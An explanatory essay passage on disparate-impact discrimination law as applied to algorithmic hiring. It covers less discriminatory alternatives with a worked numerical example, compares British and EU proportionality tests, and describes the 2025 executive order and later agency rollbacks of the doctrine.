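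To decide such a case, a judge has to form some view of what a good sergeant does, but need not ask whether the police department is pursuing the right goals. Similarly, if the company in Kasy's promotion example excluded more women than men by counting care duties against candidates, it would have to show that evening availability matters for the post, but not that profit matters more than its employees' families.

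American law still restricts which goals an employer may pursue, but it rules out very few. The Office of Legal Counsel, which wants employers to have wide latitude, treats a decision based on customers' racial preferences as intentional discrimination, so the owner of the shoe shop could not defend hiring the white applicant by pointing to sales. A model that predicted sales from neutral-looking features would be harder to challenge, because sales are plainly related to the job. The Office also refuses to accept a racially diverse workforce as a business goal.

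### An alternative that works equally well

New Haven's contract with the firefighters' union set the written exam at 60% of a candidate's score and the oral exam at 40%. Nearby Bridgeport counted the written exam for 30%, the oral exam for 65% and seniority for 5%, and had considerable diversity among its senior firefighters. Brodin treats Bridgeport's weighting as a less discriminatory alternative. Whether it was equally effective depends on what a fire officer has to be good at, and a union contract does not establish that.

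Software makes it easier to find alternatives to an employer's criterion. In 2024 Emily Black and colleagues argued that developers can usually build many models that predict equally well but select different people, and that firms should have a duty to look for the least discriminatory one. Rejected applicants have neither the data nor the model, so often only the firm can practically do this search.

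Suppose the employer whose test classifies 80% of applicants correctly could replace that test with one of two others. The wage is 0.5, and each group has 100 applicants.

| | Test in use | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive recruits, group 0 / group 1 | 48 / 24 | 45 / 27 | 42 / 28 |
| Unproductive recruits, group 0 / group 1 | 8 / 14 | 6 / 16 | 5 / 17 |
| Share of applicants hired | 56% / 38% | 51% / 43% | 47% / 45% |
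| Lower rate ÷ higher rate | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Employer's profit | 25 | 25 | 24 |

Test B is equally profitable and meets the four-fifths threshold, so an employer would have little excuse for refusing it. Test C nearly closes the gap but costs the employer 4% of its profit. If "equally effective" means "no less profitable", the employer may reject Test C.

The phrase also determines the objective by which an alternative is judged. The hospital software that used cost as a proxy for need would have become less discriminatory if its developers had predicted illness instead. That alternative was better at finding sick patients but would probably have been worse at predicting cost, so a court that judged it by cost prediction would have rejected the best available remedy.

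In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas showed that numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm. Someone searching old records can find an alternative that looks better only because it fits chance patterns in them, so they conclude that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness. The Office of Legal Counsel would resolve such doubts in the employer's favour. On its reading, an alternative must match the current practice in both cost and results, and the complainant loses if a match on either is reasonably debatable. The cost requirement matters a great deal for police exams. Brodin cites a testing firm that offers exams for under $20 a candidate, whereas Boston's broader 2002 exam cost $1.3 million to develop. Brodin denies that cost can justify excluding a protected group.

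The employer with perfect information fails the first step but wins the case by showing that productivity is related to the job. The third step does not change this on any reading that requires an alternative to be equally profitable, because every other selection would earn less. The legal outcome is therefore the same as under error-rate balance.

### Proportionate means in Britain and the EU

Indirect discrimination is the British and EU term for the same problem, and the tests differ. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, the employer must show that its criterion is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives require the means to be appropriate and necessary. In 1986 the European Court of Justice applied an early version of this test to Bilka, a German department store whose pension scheme excluded many part-time workers, most of them women. The store could justify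 the exclusion only if it met a real business need and was necessary to meet it.

Proportionality lets a court weigh the employer's gain against the harm to the people excluded. In a case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2012, a police organisation had begun to require a law degree for its top pay grade. Terence Homer, a legal adviser in his sixties, would have retired before he could finish one. The court found that the rule disadvantaged him because of his age, and told the employment tribunal to compare the rule's effect on people in his position with the importance of the employer's aim. A tribunal applying this reasoning to the three tests could decide that one unit of profit does not justify a ratio of 0.68, and in effect require Test C.

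British courts also hold that saving money cannot by itself justify indirect discrimination, although an employer may point to its need to live within its means. Outsiders therefore have more influence over how much the employer's aim counts than over what it is, since the employer proposes the aim and courts accept most genuine business aims.

### Merit as a reason to abandon the doctrine

In his executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump objected to disparate impact in the name of merit. He argued that fear of lawsuits keeps employers from using sound, job-related assessments, so people miss out on jobs that suit their skills. He also argued that employers balance their workforce by race to protect themselves from these lawsuits. The Office of Legal Counsel builds on the second point and argues that if the Constitution bars the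 government from discriminating by race, it also bars the government from pressuring employers to do so.

New Haven is the best example for this side. The city discarded its exam results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and the Supreme Court held that it had no strong basis for the fear. Employers also face a real burden, because almost any criterion affects some group more than another, and the Uniform Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that links scores to performance. A small firm could easily conclude that it is cheaper to drop a useful test.

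But the order gives no figures on how often this happens, and it exaggerates the doctrine by describing a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The city that used the sergeants' exam overcame that presumption even though the exam was only just valid. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. In *Griggs* itself, the Court wrote that Congress had made job qualifications "the controlling factor".

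Defenders can go further and claim that the doctrine protects merit, because it makes employers produce evidence, and Duke Power had none. The Office of Legal Counsel would now presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job, though the Court struck down essentially these two requirements in 1971. The Office explains the difference by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But a firm with a cleaner history could then impose the same useless requirements based only on a vice-president's opinion.

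The dispute is partly about what discrimination law is for. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, distinguish an anti-classification principle, under which decision-makers should ignore race and sex, from an anti-subordination principle, under which the law should dismantle the hierarchies that keep some groups down. They argue that most fairness metrics follow the anti-classification principle and can legitimise inequality by making a decision look neutral. The executive order also follows that principle. Disparate impact law moves only a little way towards anti-subordination. The Court in *Griggs* recognised that segregated schools had disadvantaged Black workers, but a test that predicts performance remains lawful even if bad schooling explains who fails it.

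### What has changed since April 2025

The order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, review pending cases and start removing the doctrine from their regulations, but it could not repeal a statute. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

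For employers, the main change is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion, dated 9 June 2026, calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. Under the new standard, as the Justice Department summarises it, employers must show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or helps to serve a valid business purpose. By late October the EEOC had rescinded its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers about a criterion that depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest. That month it also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

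Courts do not have to follow the opinion. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII and that people can still bring private and state-law claims. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers. When the opinion appeared, the Supreme Court had not decided whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional, a question it expressly left open in the New Haven case. Earlier in 2026, though, the Court limited a similar rule in the Voting Rights Act to situations that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel expects the same reasoning to apply to employment.

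Evidence for private claims may become harder to get. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report the demographic make-up of their workforces each year. These reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so they cannot establish a selection rate, though they can give an outsider a first reason to ask for one.
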